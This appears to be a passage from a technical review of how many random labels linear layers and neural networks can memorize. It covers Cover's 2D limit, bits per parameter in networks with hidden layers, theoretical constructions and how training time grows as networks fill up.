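With D = 10 and N = 10, the sum counts every subset of nine objects, so the probability is 1. With N = 20, it counts exactly half of the subsets of 19 objects, so the probability is one half. With N = 30, the probability is 3.1%.

The formula is also the probability that N − 1 tosses of a fair coin give fewer than D heads. Suppose an experimenter keeps adding random points until no boundary fits them. Cover showed that the largest number that still fits has the same distribution as the number of tosses needed to get D heads, with a mean and median of 2D and a standard deviation of √(2D). For D = 10, the standard deviation is about 4.5 points around a mean of 20, and for D = 1,000 it is about 45 points around a mean of 2,000. As D grows, fitting therefore goes from almost always possible to almost never possible over a range that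 is a smaller fraction of N.

| Input dimension D | N = 1.5D | N = 2D | N = 2.5D | N = 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 50% | 15% | 3.1% |
| 40 | 99.5% | 50% | 2.2% | 0.01% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 50% | under 0.1% | under 0.01% |

Cover called 2D the natural separating capacity in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities* (1965). The limit also holds for curved boundaries that depend linearly on their coefficients. A general quadratic surface in ten dimensions has 66 coefficients, so it can separate about 132 randomly labelled points.

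The 2D limit also affects whether cross-entropy training settles at finite weights. *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2018) applies Cover's result to logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy. In high dimensions, a data set with fewer than 2D points almost always has a boundary that fits it, and the loss keeps falling as the weights grow. With more than 2D points, the loss has a minimum at finite weights, where training settles.

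### A trained layer with 40 labels

Liu's layer has 40 possible labels instead of two. Liu trained it on up to 400 points with D at 10, 20, 30 and 40, using a learning rate of 0.01 throughout. The loss was cross-entropy, and the optimizer was Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step for each weight.

For each D, the number of memorized points first rises one for one with N, because the layer gets every label right, and then flattens. It flattens at roughly 40, 80, 120 and 160 points for the four input dimensions, or about four points per dimension. With D = 40, 160 labels of 5.32 bits each make 851 bits in 1,600 weights, or 0.53 bits per weight. The other three values of D give the same number of bits per weight.

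According to Liu, the learning rate of 0.01 is too small for an input dimension of D = 10, which causes the slow rise after the ceiling, and too large for D = 40, which causes the drop below the peak.

Even for a well-trained layer, the number of correct predictions can be expected to keep rising with the size of the data set well past the point where the layer stops fitting every label. A Hebbian rule, which requires no repeated training, shows this. For two labels, it multiplies each input by its label (+1 or −1) and uses the sum as the weights. Each point shifts the sum slightly towards its own label, so the rule gets a fraction of about Φ(√(D/N)) of the training labels right, where Φ(x) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of x. With D = 10, that is about 540 of 1,000 points and 2,080 of 4,000, so the excess over chance doubles from 40 to 80 when the data set quadruples.

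#### Sharpness near the ceiling

Liu also measured sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss). It measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes in the most strongly curved direction. As N grew, sharpness jumped near the memorization ceiling. Liu conjectures that many data points pull the weights in conflicting directions and create narrow valleys in the loss, and compares this to jamming.

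There is a simpler reason to expect a jump. With two labels, a point adds curvature in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the network's confidence in the point's label. A point at 99% confidence adds only about 4% as much as one at 50%. The curvature shrinks towards zero while the layer fits every point with growing confidence, but once some points stay unfitted, their curvature remains.

It is less clear whether the higher sharpness caused the drop at D = 40. Plain gradient descent overshoots when the sharpness exceeds a threshold of 2 divided by the learning rate, here 200, but the sharpness of a loss averaged over 160 Gaussian points in 40 dimensions cannot go much above 1. Adam can overshoot at lower sharpness because it divides each gradient by its recent size, so its steps stay sizeable even when the gradients are small.

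The comparison with jamming is also limited because the networks in the experiments by Geiger and colleagues had hidden layers, so training could get stuck. Cross-entropy on a linear layer is convex, so it has no poor local minima. If any weights fit every point, training with small enough steps eventually finds such weights.

#### Which points the layer stores

Liu found no clear correlation between a point's loss before training and its loss after training. This agrees with theory for a layer with more points than it can fit. Cross-entropy then has one best set of predictions, and long enough training reaches it from any starting weights. Which points the layer gets right therefore depends on the positions and labels of all the points, not on their initial losses.

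### What theory predicts for more than two labels

There is no formula as simple as Cover's for three or more labels. De Loera and Hogan (2019), in *Stochastic Tverberg theorems and their applications in multi-class logistic regression, data separability*, noted that the first generalization had appeared only in 2018, and their theorems give bounds instead of an exact count. Physicists had studied the problem earlier in the limit of large input dimension. Nadal and Rau (1991), in *Storage capacity of a Potts-perceptron*, found that the capacity is proportional to the input dimension, with a factor that depends on the number of possible outputs. Liu's linear growth with D agrees with this.

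The size of the factor for 40 labels follows from the cost argument that Clark and Sompolinsky used for a required margin. With V labels it goes as follows:

1. The layer has V weights for each input dimension. Adding the same number to all V of them raises every logit equally and changes no prediction, so only V − 1 are free.
2. Before the layer adjusts to a point, that point's V logits are independent random numbers from the bell curve. The cost of storing the point is the smallest sum of squared changes that puts the correct logit on top.
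3. The average cost multiplied by the number of points per dimension cannot exceed V − 1.

With two labels, the correct logit is the smaller of the two half of the time. Moving both logits to their midpoint then covers a squared distance of half the squared gap between them. When the correct logit is already larger, the distance is zero. The average squared distance is one half, which gives Cover's result of two points per dimension.

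| Possible labels V | Average cost per point | Points per input dimension | Bits per free weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 1.09 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 40 | about 3.6 | about 11 | about 1.5 |

The value for three labels matches the capacity of 2.40 that *Multi-state neural networks based upon spin-glasses* gives for networks with three-state units. The value for 40 labels comes from a numerical estimate of the average cost. The argument assumes a large D, so it is rough for ten input dimensions.

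Even so, the prediction is almost three times Liu's measurement. A layer with D = 40 should be able to fit about 430 points, more than the 400 in Liu's largest data set, but the trained layer got only about 160 right. A Hebbian layer, in which the weights for each label are the sum of the inputs with that label, would do about as well. Each point adds about 40 to the logit of its own label, while the other 399 points add noise with a standard deviation of about 20 to every logit. The correct logit is then the largest of the 40 for roughly 170 of the 400 points.

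The ceiling of four points per dimension is therefore more likely due to the training settings than to the layer, as its dependence on the learning rate suggests. If so, sharpness jumps at the data set size where this training stops fitting every point, which is well below the number of points the weights could fit.

#### One label for every point

The cost per point grows with the number of labels because the correct logit has to beat the strongest of its rivals, and the largest of many random numbers grows with how many there are. Two papers from 2026 worked out the consequence for the extreme case in which every point has its own label. Inputs and labels are both random vectors of D numbers, the layer is a D × D matrix, and a label's logit is the match between its vector and the layer's output. With logarithms to base e, the largest number of points that the layer can store satisfies

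N·ln N = D²/2.

*Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) derived this threshold with methods from statistical physics, by studying a version of the problem in which each point has its own set of competing labels. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proved it for the original problem. With D = 100, the threshold is about 755 points for 10,000 weights, or 0.72 bits per weight.

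The formula is accurate only for very large layers. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction that would raise the estimate for D = 100 to about 1,200 points. Giorlandino and colleagues trained linear layers with Adam and cross-entropy, the same optimizer and loss that Liu used, and the layers stored more than the uncorrected formula predicts at the sizes they tested. They also studied linear networks with a narrower middle layer, where halving the width lowered the predicted threshold for N·ln N only from 0.50·D² to 0.46·D².

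The best weights also store more samples than a Hebbian rule does. Barnfield and colleagues proved that the Hebbian matrix works if D² is more than 8N·ln N, which is four times as many weights as the best matrix needs. According to Giorlandino and colleagues, the Hebbian rule makes the correct logits large on average but lets them vary widely, while the best weights raise each one just above the likely value of the largest incorrect logit for the same input.

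The logarithm disappears under a looser criterion for retrieval. Barnfield and colleagues required the correct logit only to exceed the average of the largest incorrect logits, for example the top 10%. The capacity is then proportional to the number of weights. For the top 10%, it is about 0.25·D² points, or about 2,500 points for D = 100. Their formula is Gardner's formula for a required margin, with the margin set by the share of incorrect logits included in the average.

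### Inputs that are not Gaussian

Cover's count does not depend on the shape of the input distribution, so the 2D limit applies to both photographs and noise if the points are in general position. The count does not measure how badly a layer performs beyond that limit. *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels* (Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues, 2022) examines this by comparing the lowest training loss on real images with the loss that theory predicts for Gaussian inputs.

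They gave random binary labels to MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and grayscale CIFAR-10 photographs. They first passed each image through a fixed transformation, partly because some pixels in raw images are always zero. Then they fitted linear classifiers with almost no penalty on the weights and plotted the loss against the number of points per input dimension. The losses for all three data sets fell on the Gaussian curve, for both squared error and hinge loss.

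Part of the reason is that weights can undo many changes to the inputs. If all inputs become ten times larger in one direction, weights a tenth as large in that direction give the same logits. When training penalizes large weights, rescaling them also changes the penalty, and the loss then depended on the inputs' covariance (how their coordinates vary together). With the right covariance, the Gaussian prediction still fitted the image data closely.

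Images also form groups, unlike points drawn from a single Gaussian cloud. Gerace and colleagues proved that, when the labels are random, the positions of the groups do not affect the lowest loss in the limit of many points and dimensions. If the groups all have the same covariance, the mixture behaves exactly like one cloud. When they built two groups with very different covariances, the loss differed slightly from the single-cloud prediction. They suspect that real images match the prediction so well because such differences are small and because the transformations make the groups more alike.

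These proofs cover convex losses, such as hinge loss and squared error. The extension to the minimum number of wrong predictions is only a conjecture.

*Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) notes that Gardner's method gives a higher capacity for correlated patterns, although capacity still grows in proportion to the input dimension. This is consistent with Cover's count, because correlations between the inputs cannot change that count if the labels are fair coin flips. A higher capacity therefore has to come from the labels. For example, if one label is more common, the labels take less information to specify.

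#### Where the input dimension misleads

The number of random binary labels a linear layer can fit depends on the rank of the data, which is the number of independent directions in which the inputs vary. If images of 1,000 pixels all lie in a ten-dimensional flat subspace, the layer can fit about 20 labels, not 2,000. Gerace and colleagues state this as a rule, with the rank replacing the number of input coordinates.

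A little noise in the other 990 directions puts the points back in general position and restores the full capacity of 2,000. But if the noise is a thousandth of the size of the main signal, the layer needs weights about a thousand times larger to use those directions. General position doesn't limit how large the weights must be, so a training run of normal length may not reach the full capacity.

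Tight clusters cause the same problem. Suppose 1,000 points with random binary labels form 50 clusters of 20 points, and the points in each cluster almost coincide. A layer with weights of moderate size gives all 20 the same label. Even if it can choose the more common label in every cluster, it gets an average of 11.8 points in 20 right, or about 588 of the 1,000. The groups in Gerace and colleagues' theorem don't cause this problem because each of them is spread out in every direction.

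Fitting different labels to two nearly identical points requires large weights. If the points are a distance δ apart, 90% confidence in both labels requires the logit difference to change by 4.4 between them. The weights that set this difference must therefore have a norm of at least 4.4/δ, or 440 for points 0.01 apart. Clark and Sompolinsky's unadjusted margins and Cover's count do not account for this requirement when applied to the two points as ordinary members of a random sample.

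The count fails when the data contain two exact copies of an input, because a network gives the same answer to both. With 40 possible labels, two copies get different random labels 97.5% of the time, and the network can then get at most one of them right. *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets* extends this to networks that give the same answer wherever an object appears in an image. For these networks, a picture and a shifted version of it are copies, so only pictures that differ by more than a shift count towards N.

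## Network size in networks with hidden layers

With a fixed number of labels, a linear layer can grow only by taking more inputs. A network with a hidden layer can also grow in width, W. Researchers disagree about which measure of size then determines capacity: the number of parameters P, the width alone, or the width times the input dimension D.

Many experiments cannot distinguish these three measures. If a network has one hidden layer and few labels, most of its weights connect the inputs to the hidden units, so P is close to D × W. Widening such a network while keeping D fixed increases all three measures in proportion. Separating them requires varying D or adding a second hidden layer, because the W × W weights between two hidden layers make P grow with the square of the width.

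### Liu's networks with ten inputs

In *Memory 2*, Liu used a network that mapped ten input numbers to W hidden units, then to ten numbers, and then to the logits of ten labels. Without biases, the network had P = 20W + 100 parameters. Liu varied W and N, trained with Adam and cross-entropy, and calculated the number of memorized bits from the final loss.

Capacity rose in proportion to P, at about 2.4 bits per parameter. At that rate, a network with W = 100 and 2,100 parameters holds about 5,000 bits, or 1,500 labels of 3.32 bits each. The number of memorized bits did not level off cleanly as N grew. Liu attributes this to jamming and expects that a lower learning rate would have given smoother curves, so better training might also raise the number of bits per parameter.

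A linear model stored about 1 bit per parameter. Liu concludes that linear models cannot explain the 2 to 3.6 bits measured elsewhere, and that a network with one hidden layer is the simplest model that might. But part of the gap may come from training. The capacity estimate for linear layers is 1.8 bits per free weight for 4 labels and 1.5 for 40, so better training could close perhaps half of the gap.

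Capacity also depends on the activation function. Networks using SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, or the square of ReLU stored more than networks using ReLU. The third and fourth powers of ReLU should in theory store even more, but they made training unstable. Liu also tried sin(f·x) with different frequencies f. Capacity was low at a low frequency because the sine is then almost a straight line. If the hidden units were exactly linear, a network with 2,100 weights would compute only a 10 × 10 matrix, and widening it further would not increase capacity. Capacity rose with f until training became unstable, which Liu describes as a trade-off between memorization and stability.

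### Width times input dimension

Theoretical results have long suggested that the number of points a network with one hidden layer can memorize scales with D × W, the number of inputs times the number of hidden units. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) describes a 1988 construction by Baum that stores N points with binary labels in about N/D hidden units, each either on or off. A later construction with ReLU units needs four times as many but can store any real number as a label. For 10,000 points with 100 inputs each, Baum's network needs about 100 hidden units, while the construction of Zhang and colleagues needs 10,000 because it uses one unit per point.

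Nishiyama and Ohzeki (2024) report the most direct experimental test in *Solution Space and Storage Capacity of Fully Connected Two-Layer Neural Networks*. They held D × W at 10,000 and varied the network's shape from about 71 inputs and 141 hidden units to about 707 inputs and 14 hidden units. The inputs were Gaussian and the labels were random and binary. They trained only the hidden weights, using Adam and hinge loss for up to 5,000 epochs.

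With ReLU, the final loss jumped at about 2.5 points per weight for every network shape. Capacity therefore stayed near 25,000 points while the width fell tenfold, so width alone cannot be the measure of capacity. With the S-shaped erf function, the loss depended on the network's shape, and the researchers estimated a limit only for the network with the most inputs per hidden unit, at about 3.8 points per weight.

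Gradient descent provably achieves this scaling, up to logarithmic factors, in a single large step on randomly labelled Gaussian inputs when the hidden units start with mutually perpendicular weights (Daniely, 2020, *Memorizing Gaussians with no over-parameterizaion via gradient decent on neural networks*). The step adds a small multiple of every training input to each unit's weights, with a sign that depends on the label. Each point's own contribution then moves its output towards the correct sign by an amount proportional to ln D, while the rest of the output is only of order √(ln D). For large D, the output therefore has the correct sign on every point. The Hebbian rule for linear layers works in much the same way.

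For a network with D inputs and W hidden units, the theorem covers up to D·W/(ln D)⁴ points. W must be at least (ln D)⁴, and it can be at most D because the starting weight vectors are perpendicular, so the theorem applies only when D is above roughly 5,500. With 10,000 inputs and 10,000 hidden units, it guarantees about 14,000 points for 100 million weights. This is useful evidence about how capacity scales, but the number is far too low as an estimate of capacity. The theorem also requires the activation's average slope on Gaussian inputs to be zero, which rules out ReLU but not the absolute value function.

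### A second hidden layer

Liu also trained networks with two hidden layers of width W, still with ten inputs and ten labels. These networks have P = W² + 20W + 100 parameters, so doubling W from 100 to 200 multiplies P by about 3.6, from 12,100 to 44,100. The number of memorized bits grew in proportion to W, not P, so bits per parameter fell as the networks got wider.

Liu measured this only at a fixed input dimension D. Liu conjectures that if D grew along with W, the inputs would contribute one factor of W and the width another, so capacity would again be proportional to P. Liu also offers an untested explanation for why transformers show capacity proportional to P. Their perceptrons have one hidden layer, and the connections that bypass each block make the blocks act side by side, so extra depth works like extra width.

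The proportionality to W may not be a limit of the networks themselves. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers*, proved that a ReLU network with two hidden layers can store most data sets of N points with a width of order √N, and that a width of smaller order is not enough. Doubling the width should therefore let the network store about four times as many points. They also showed that, for deeper networks, a number of hidden-layer weights proportional to N is enough.

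Experiments by Geiger and colleagues also contradict the width rule. In very long training runs, their networks of equal size failed at the same number of points per parameter at every depth they tried. Liu's result may therefore come from shorter or less carefully tuned training, or from using only ten inputs. Repeating the sweep with longer training, once at D = 10 and once with D growing alongside W, would distinguish between these explanations.

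The question also affects the weight-norm experiment in *How does memorization affect l2?*, where the norm grew most at 3,200 points. The post estimates a capacity of about 5,000 points by assuming 2 bits for each of roughly 10,000 parameters. But the network has two hidden layers, and if the bits follow W when D is fixed, no single rate per parameter applies to it. The network also has 12,600 weights, which would raise the estimate to about 6,200. The experiment doubled N at each step, so the true peak could be anywhere between 1,600 and 6,400. Both estimates fall in that range, so the peak is weak evidence for either.

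### Storable and trainable capacity

The storable capacity of a network is the largest number of random labels that some choice of weights can fit, and the trainable capacity is the largest number that a given training procedure fits. The two are equal for a linear layer trained long enough with cross-entropy. With hidden layers, training can get stuck, so the trainable capacity can be smaller.

*Exact full-RSB SAT/UNSAT transition in infinitely wide two-layer neural networks*, by Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi, calculates the storage capacity of very wide networks with one hidden layer, in which each hidden unit receives a separate part of the input. The simplest version of the calculation assumes that the suitable weights form one connected region, and it gives 2.93 points per weight for ReLU. That assumption fails above 1.72 points per weight, where the region starts to break up. Allowing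 for one level of splitting lowers the capacity to 2.66, and allowing for a full hierarchy of regions within regions gives the exact value, 2.65. The exact values for other activation functions are 2.38 for swish (also called SiLU), 2.37 for erf and 2.30 for tanh.

Annesi and colleagues then ran gradient descent on ReLU networks of this type with 100 hidden units, for up to 100,000 epochs. Gradient descent stopped finding solutions before the size of the data sets reached the calculated capacity. They leave open whether a better algorithm could find solutions for larger data sets.

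Nishiyama and Ohzeki did the same kind of calculation for fully connected networks, allowing for one level of splitting. The hidden units in these networks can specialize. In the calculation, the weights from one input to different hidden units become as negatively correlated as possible, which they call a division of labour. This division raises the capacity for ReLU from 2.66 to 3.81.

| Network with binary labels | Storable points per weight | Points per weight reached in training |
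|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | 2 | 2, with long enough training |
| Separate inputs, ReLU | 2.65 | below 2.65 |
| Fully connected, ReLU | about 3.8 | about 2.5 |
| Fully connected, erf | about 4.2 | about 3.8 |

The gap is much smaller for erf than for ReLU. In the calculation, the suitable weights of a ReLU network start to split into separate regions at 0.9 points per weight. For erf, the first sign of splitting appears at about 3.9, close to where training failed. Nishiyama and Ohzeki argue that gradient descent gets trapped in local minima once the regions have split. This explanation fits erf well, but ReLU training kept working far beyond the splitting point, so splitting cannot be the whole explanation for ReLU.

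#### Networks with far fewer parameters than points

Weights can in principle store many more points than there are weights. Vardi and colleagues proved that a ReLU network only 12 units wide can store N points with about √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, as long as the points are not too close together. Their network works as follows:

1. Project all the points onto a line, stretched so that neighbours are at least 2 apart.
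2. Sort the points along the line and divide them into about √N groups of about √N points. For each group, write the rounded positions one after another as the binary digits of a single large number, and write the labels as the digits of another.
3. When an input arrives, select the two numbers that belong to its group. Read off the stored positions one at a time, and output the label that goes with the position that matches.

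For 10,000 points with binary labels, this means roughly 100 groups, each with a 100-bit number that stores its labels. The labels still take 10,000 bits, but a few very long weights hold them. Vardi and colleagues proved that using fewer parameters than points requires correspondingly longer weights. The usual 32-bit floating-point number has only 24 significant bits, too few to store one group's labels.

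They left open whether standard training can find such weights, but it seems very unlikely to. To read the digits, the network applies a sawtooth function repeatedly, and each application doubles the slope, so the output becomes extremely sensitive to small changes in the stored number. A training step that corrected one label would change many others. Trained networks also make little use of the precision they have. Morris and colleagues doubled the number of bits per weight and gained only 9% in capacity.

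The proofs also allow only very small changes to the inputs. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, required the network to give the right label everywhere within a certain radius of each point. This radius was a fraction ρ of half the smallest distance between points with different labels. They proved that about √N parameters are still enough if ρ is at most 1/(5N√D), which is two millionths for 10,000 points in 100 dimensions. Above that value, the number of parameters in their constructions grows with ρ and reaches the order of N·D² as ρ approaches 1. Their bounds do not settle whether about √N parameters would also be enough for somewhat larger ρ.

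The trick also depends on having a finite set of labels. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) shows that if the labels can be any real numbers in an interval, a network needs at least as many parameters (P) as points (N). The lists of N outputs that the network can produce form a set of at most P dimensions, while the set of all possible lists of N labels has N dimensions.

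*Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets* gives bounds on network size that depend on how the points of two classes are arranged, not on how many points there are. The bounds are small when each class occupies a few well-separated regions. Random labels remove that advantage because a point's neighbours share its label only by chance.

### Samples per parameter and bits per parameter

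In *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) found that trained networks often fit far fewer samples than they have parameters, contrary to the common belief that they can fit at least as many. They measured each network's effective model complexity, the largest number of samples it could fit, with no errors allowed. They raised the number of samples step by step, starting from new random weights each time. When a network failed, they tried three more sets of starting weights before accepting the result. Requiring only 98% accuracy made no significant difference.

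The experiments also included checks that training had not stopped too early. The slope of the loss had to be close to zero, the loss had to have gone ten epochs without falling, and it could not curve noticeably downwards in any direction. The main data set had 20 million synthetic images in ten classes, and the networks included MLPs, convolutional networks and vision transformers.

The networks fitted significantly fewer randomly labelled samples than they had parameters, and the number of samples they fitted grew roughly linearly with the number of parameters. Convolutional networks fitted more random labels per parameter than the other designs, and adding layers was more efficient than widening existing ones. In one experiment, a convolutional network with 8-bit weights fitted a quarter as many randomly labelled images as it had parameters. The researchers did not compare cross-entropy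 with squared error, but they found that label smoothing, which softens the targets of cross-entropy, reduced capacity.

Whether a network can fit more samples than it has parameters depends heavily on the number of possible labels. A network that stores 2.4 bits per parameter can store 2.4 labels per parameter if there are two possible labels, but only 0.72 if there are ten and 0.45 if there are forty. Liu's networks therefore also stored fewer points than they had parameters. Several of the results are similar when converted to bits per parameter.

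| Source | Network | Labels | Points per parameter | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geiger and colleagues | Fully connected, ReLU | 2 | 2.8 to 2.9 | 2.8 to 2.9 |
| Nishiyama and Ohzeki | One hidden layer, ReLU | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Liu | One hidden layer | 10 | 0.72 | 2.4 |
| Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues | Convolutional, 8-bit weights | 10 | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The fully connected networks all stored between 2.4 and 2.9 bits per parameter, although the experiments used different losses and criteria. Longer training may explain why Geiger and colleagues found a slightly higher value than Nishiyama and Ohzeki.

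The low figure for the convolutional network probably has several causes. The test required every label to be right, whereas Liu's measure counts partial knowledge. The inputs were images, and Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that networks could fit more points when Gaussian noise replaced the images. Low precision may also have reduced the figure, but 0.83 bits is only about a tenth of what an 8-bit weight can hold.

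Another result from Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues suggests that the amount of information in the labels did not limit these networks. When they merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 at random into fewer classes, random labels became harder to fit, although each label took fewer bits to specify. If storage had been the limit, the labels should have become easier to fit. The researchers suggest that with few classes, a network has to give the same label to many dissimilar images, which conflicts with its inductive bias.

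Convolutional networks with ReLU also fitted more data than those with tanh. In the fully connected experiments, however, ReLU did worse than erf, which is similar to tanh. ReLU was again better in the calculations for networks with separate inputs. The best activation function for memorization therefore seems to depend on how the network's units are connected.

The estimate also depends, to a lesser extent, on how researchers summarize the measurements. Song and Ye fitted a line to capacity against P and got a slope of 0.785 bits per parameter. Forcing the line through the origin raises the figure to 0.830.

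#### A random table of bits

The April 2025 blog post *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* gives the simplest demonstration that a network can memorize about 2 bits per parameter. The data are an m × m table filled with random zeros and ones. The network receives a row and a column as two tokens, adds their vectors, passes the sum through one hidden layer of ReLU units and predicts the bit in that cell. Every training step uses the whole table.

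The loss reached zero once the network had about m²/2 parameters, provided the token vectors had about as many entries as the network had hidden units. The result was similar when every token had its own input. The author set aside runs in which the token vectors were also trained, because they behaved differently.

The post illustrates how such a network can work with a table whose rows are 1 1 1, 0 1 0 and 1 0 1. One hidden unit is active only for the four corner cells, and another only for the middle cells of the top two rows. Adding their outputs reproduces the table. Each unit is active where a chosen set of rows meets a chosen set of columns, and specifying it takes only about 2m numbers. Trained units are messier, since their weights take fractional values and the output layer can subtract one pattern from another.

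The best construction the author found stored 1.58 bits per parameter, and trained networks stored about a quarter more. In the hand-coding challenge, the first handwritten weights also fell short of trained ones.

### Calculating the weights directly

Mathematical constructions for storing facts have come closer to trained networks since late 2025, and their parameter counts help explain the D × W rule. Each starts from the counting argument that N random labels take N·log₂V bits to specify, so P has to grow in proportion to N·log V if every weight holds a fixed number of bits. Basareh and colleagues report that capacity grows exponentially with width in their transformers, but this can hold only over a limited range of sizes, because P grows only with the square of the width.

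Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, in *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs*, explain their method with inputs in which one coordinate is +1, another is −1 and the rest are zero. The network is gated, meaning each hidden unit multiplies two functions of the input. One function, the gate, is zero for every unit except the one that matches the +1. That unit's other function picks out the weight attached to the −1, which is the stored number with its sign reversed. With 100 coordinates, one 100 × 100 matrix holds a separate number for each of the 9,900 possible inputs.

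For general inputs, the construction uses fixed random gate weights, so the output is a linear function of the remaining D × W weights. Storing N numbers then means solving N linear equations, which works when D × W is at least about N. To store labels, the construction gives each label a random code with a length proportional to log V and stores each part of the code separately. For well-spread label vectors, the total number of parameters is proportional to N·log V, which matches the counting argument.

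Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, removed the need to solve equations. Both sets of input weights are random, and the output weights are a sum over all the facts of the label's vector times the hidden layer's response to the input. If the input and label vectors are spread evenly in all directions, the correct label's lead over its strongest rival is at least

1 − C·√(N·ln N / (D·W)),

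where C is a constant. The 1 is the fact's own contribution, and the second term is interference from all the other facts. Labels are decodable if the lead is positive, so D × W has to exceed a multiple of N·ln N. The logarithm arises because each fact can have its own label, and specifying one of N labels takes log₂N bits. The number of facts per parameter therefore falls slowly as the network grows, while the number of bits per parameter stays about constant.

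The network needs more parameters when the vectors are clustered, because the interference grows. For evenly spread vectors, the best variant, fitted to the particular facts, needs between 10 and 104 times fewer parameters than an earlier construction. According to Hazy Research, its parameter count inside a transformer stays within a factor of 3 of that of trained networks.

A transformer also needs more than a positive lead to recall facts reliably. Garcia and colleagues trained a block that contained only attention, froze it, and inserted perceptrons that they had separately trained to store facts. A perceptron stored every fact once it was wide enough for the smallest lead to exceed zero. The whole block recalled the facts reliably only at larger widths, where the lead was big enough to outweigh the noise that attention adds to each input.

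## Training time needed to memorize

The capacity measured by training a network depends on how long the training lasts. The network sees each point once per epoch. Experiments show that the number of epochs needed to memorize the labels can fall as the data set grows, whereas it would be the same for 3,000 points as for 50,000 if the network stored each label independently. They also show that the number rises steeply as the network approaches its capacity.

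### Adding points to a wide network

Attri and Guth trained convolutional networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 with 3,125 to 50,000 images. They trained with true labels, with random labels, and with random pixels in place of the images. Random pixels, like random labels, remove any link between input and label. Each run ended when the network got every training label right, or after 100 epochs.

They first varied the network's width 128-fold to find which data sets each width could fit. For random labels, the width needed to fit N points grew roughly as N^0.4, so doubling the data set required about 1.3 times the width. The exponent was 0.2 to 0.4 for true labels and 0.5 to 0.7 for random pixels, which were the hardest to fit.

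The number of parameters grows with roughly the square of the width, so a slope of 0.5 would mean that capacity is proportional to the number of parameters. The measured slopes are scattered around that value. But a narrow network that needed 150 epochs counted as a failure, so the line depends on how fast networks memorize as well as how much they can memorize.

Attri and Guth then measured how many epochs a network of four times the base width took to reach 95% accuracy. The number fell as the data set grew and fitted the formula

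epochs = a + b/N.

With a batch size of 108 and a fixed learning rate, b was between 72,000 and 78,000 in all three conditions. The table uses b = 75,000.

| Condition | a | Epochs for N = 3,125 | Epochs for N = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 10.3 | 34 | 12 |
| Random labels | 34.7 | 59 | 36 |
| Random pixels | 29.4 | 53 | 31 |

Memorizing the larger dataset took fewer epochs but more updates. At N = 3,125, an epoch has 29 updates, so 59 epochs are about 1,700 updates. At N = 50,000, an epoch has 463 updates, so 36 epochs are almost 17,000.

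For any N, b/N epochs amount to about 700 updates. The network may therefore need about 700 updates on any points to get started, and then about 35 presentations of each randomly labelled point. If so, learning some labels doesn't make others easier to learn. With a larger data set, the start-up phase just takes fewer epochs, and the 35 presentations per point are what we would expect if the network stored each label independently. This remains a conjecture, because Attri and Guth did not identify the mechanism and ran each of the five data set sizes only once.

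#### Batch size and learning rate

In a second series, Attri and Guth raised the batch size (up to 1,728) and learning rate (up to 0.16) in proportion to N, which kept the number of updates per epoch at about 29. The networks still memorized random labels in fewer epochs when the data set was larger, though they needed slightly more epochs than with the fixed settings. This fits the start-up explanation if the relevant quantity is the number of updates multiplied by their size.

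With random pixels, the network failed to memorize data sets of 12,500 or more images within 100 epochs. It had learned the larger sets with the fixed settings, so it was large enough to memorize them. The larger training steps probably made training unstable.

#### A conflicting result

Arpit and colleagues found the opposite trend in an MLP with 4,096 units per layer, trained on MNIST with some of the images replaced by noise. The number of epochs needed to reach 100% accuracy rose with the size of the data set, and rose faster when more of the images were noise. They explain that a network eventually runs out of capacity as points are added.

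That cannot be the whole explanation, because the labels needed only a small part of this network's capacity. Its first layer alone has 3.2 million weights, while 50,000 labels take only 166,000 bits. The stricter accuracy threshold may have contributed, since the last few points can take a long time to fit. But Attri and Guth's networks also needed fewer epochs to reach 100% when the data set was larger. The two groups used different networks and training settings, and it is unclear which difference matters.

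#### Predictions on new inputs

A network could memorize by giving each new input the label of its nearest training point. If all networks measured distance the same way, they would then agree on new inputs. Attri and Guth tested this with the 20 networks they had trained from different starting weights.

They measured disagreement as the entropy (uncertainty, in bits) of the networks' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. If two networks are each certain of a different label, the disagreement is one bit. If both give each of the two labels a probability of 50%, it is zero, because their predictions are the same.

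On new random-pixel inputs, the networks disagreed about as much as they would if their predicted labels were independent. They disagreed somewhat less on photographs, perhaps because they responded to features that photographs share. They also disagreed for a while on the randomly labelled training images, before memorizing them. Networks that fit the same labels equally well therefore learn different functions, depending on their starting weights.

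### Filling the network up

Song and Ye trained two-layer transformers on random labels, with four random tokens as each input, and recorded the first epoch in which training accuracy reached 99%. They varied how full the network was by using ten data sets of 4,656 to 9,591 points and 44 network widths.

To compare these runs, they defined the capacity fraction

f = N·log₂V / (0.785·P),

which is the number of bits in the labels divided by the network's estimated capacity. For example, 6,328 labels with 115 possible values take about 43,300 bits. A network with 554,368 parameters has an estimated capacity of 435,000 bits, so f is 0.10. With 146,112 parameters, f is 0.38.

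Plotted against f, the times for all ten data sets fell roughly on one curve:

epochs ≈ 12.07·exp(11.11·f), for f between 0.018 and 0.513.

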